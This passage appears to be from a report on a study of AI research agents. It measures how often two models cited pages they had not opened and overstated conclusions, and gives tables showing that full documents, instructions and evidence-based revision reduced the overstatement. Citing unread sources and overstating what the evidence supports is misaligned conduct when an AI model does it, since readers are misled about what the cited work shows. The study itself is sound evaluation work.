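The agents often cited pages they had not opened. On ResearcherBench, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, they relied on short extracts from the search results, which are unlikely to include a limitation stated deep in a paper. Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether reading would help by turning search off and giving both models the full text of the pages they had originally cited. They also tried adding instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence.

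| Materially overstated conclusions | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original report | 29% | 61% |
| Instructions only | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents only | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents and instructions | 12% | 25% |

Using the documents and instructions together removed more than half of the overstated conclusions. One original report on systems that learn new tasks without forgetting old ones concluded that protection for old knowledge should be "soft and probabilistic, not permanently frozen", although the cited papers include successful methods that do freeze it. The version written with the documents and instructions recommended protecting old knowledge and listed both kinds of method.

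The instructions target the same quality that the judge scores, so some improvement was predictable. In a further experiment with a different measure, GPT-5 graded reports against criteria that experts had written for each question. Luna and Sonnet 5 revised their finished reports without searching again. They received either nothing new, the full text of the cited pages, or only the evidence that the scoring program had collected for and against each conclusion.

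| What the model received for the revision | Luna | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | +0.4 | +1.1 |
| Full text of the cited pages | +4.1 | +9.7 |
| Collected evidence for and against | +4.4 | +12.0 |

The original reports scored 68.3 and 64.4. Revising them without new information made them about one and a half times as long but made no statistically significant difference to the scores, as in the older experiments on self-correction. Revising with the collected evidence worked at least as well as revising with the full pages, though the evidence was only a tenth as long for Luna and a fifth as long for Sonnet 5. The reports revised with evidence were two to three times as long as the originals, which probably helped them meet more of the criteria. The models were much newer than the ChatGPT of early 2023, but an outside program could still improve their work by selecting evidence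 and asking for a revision.
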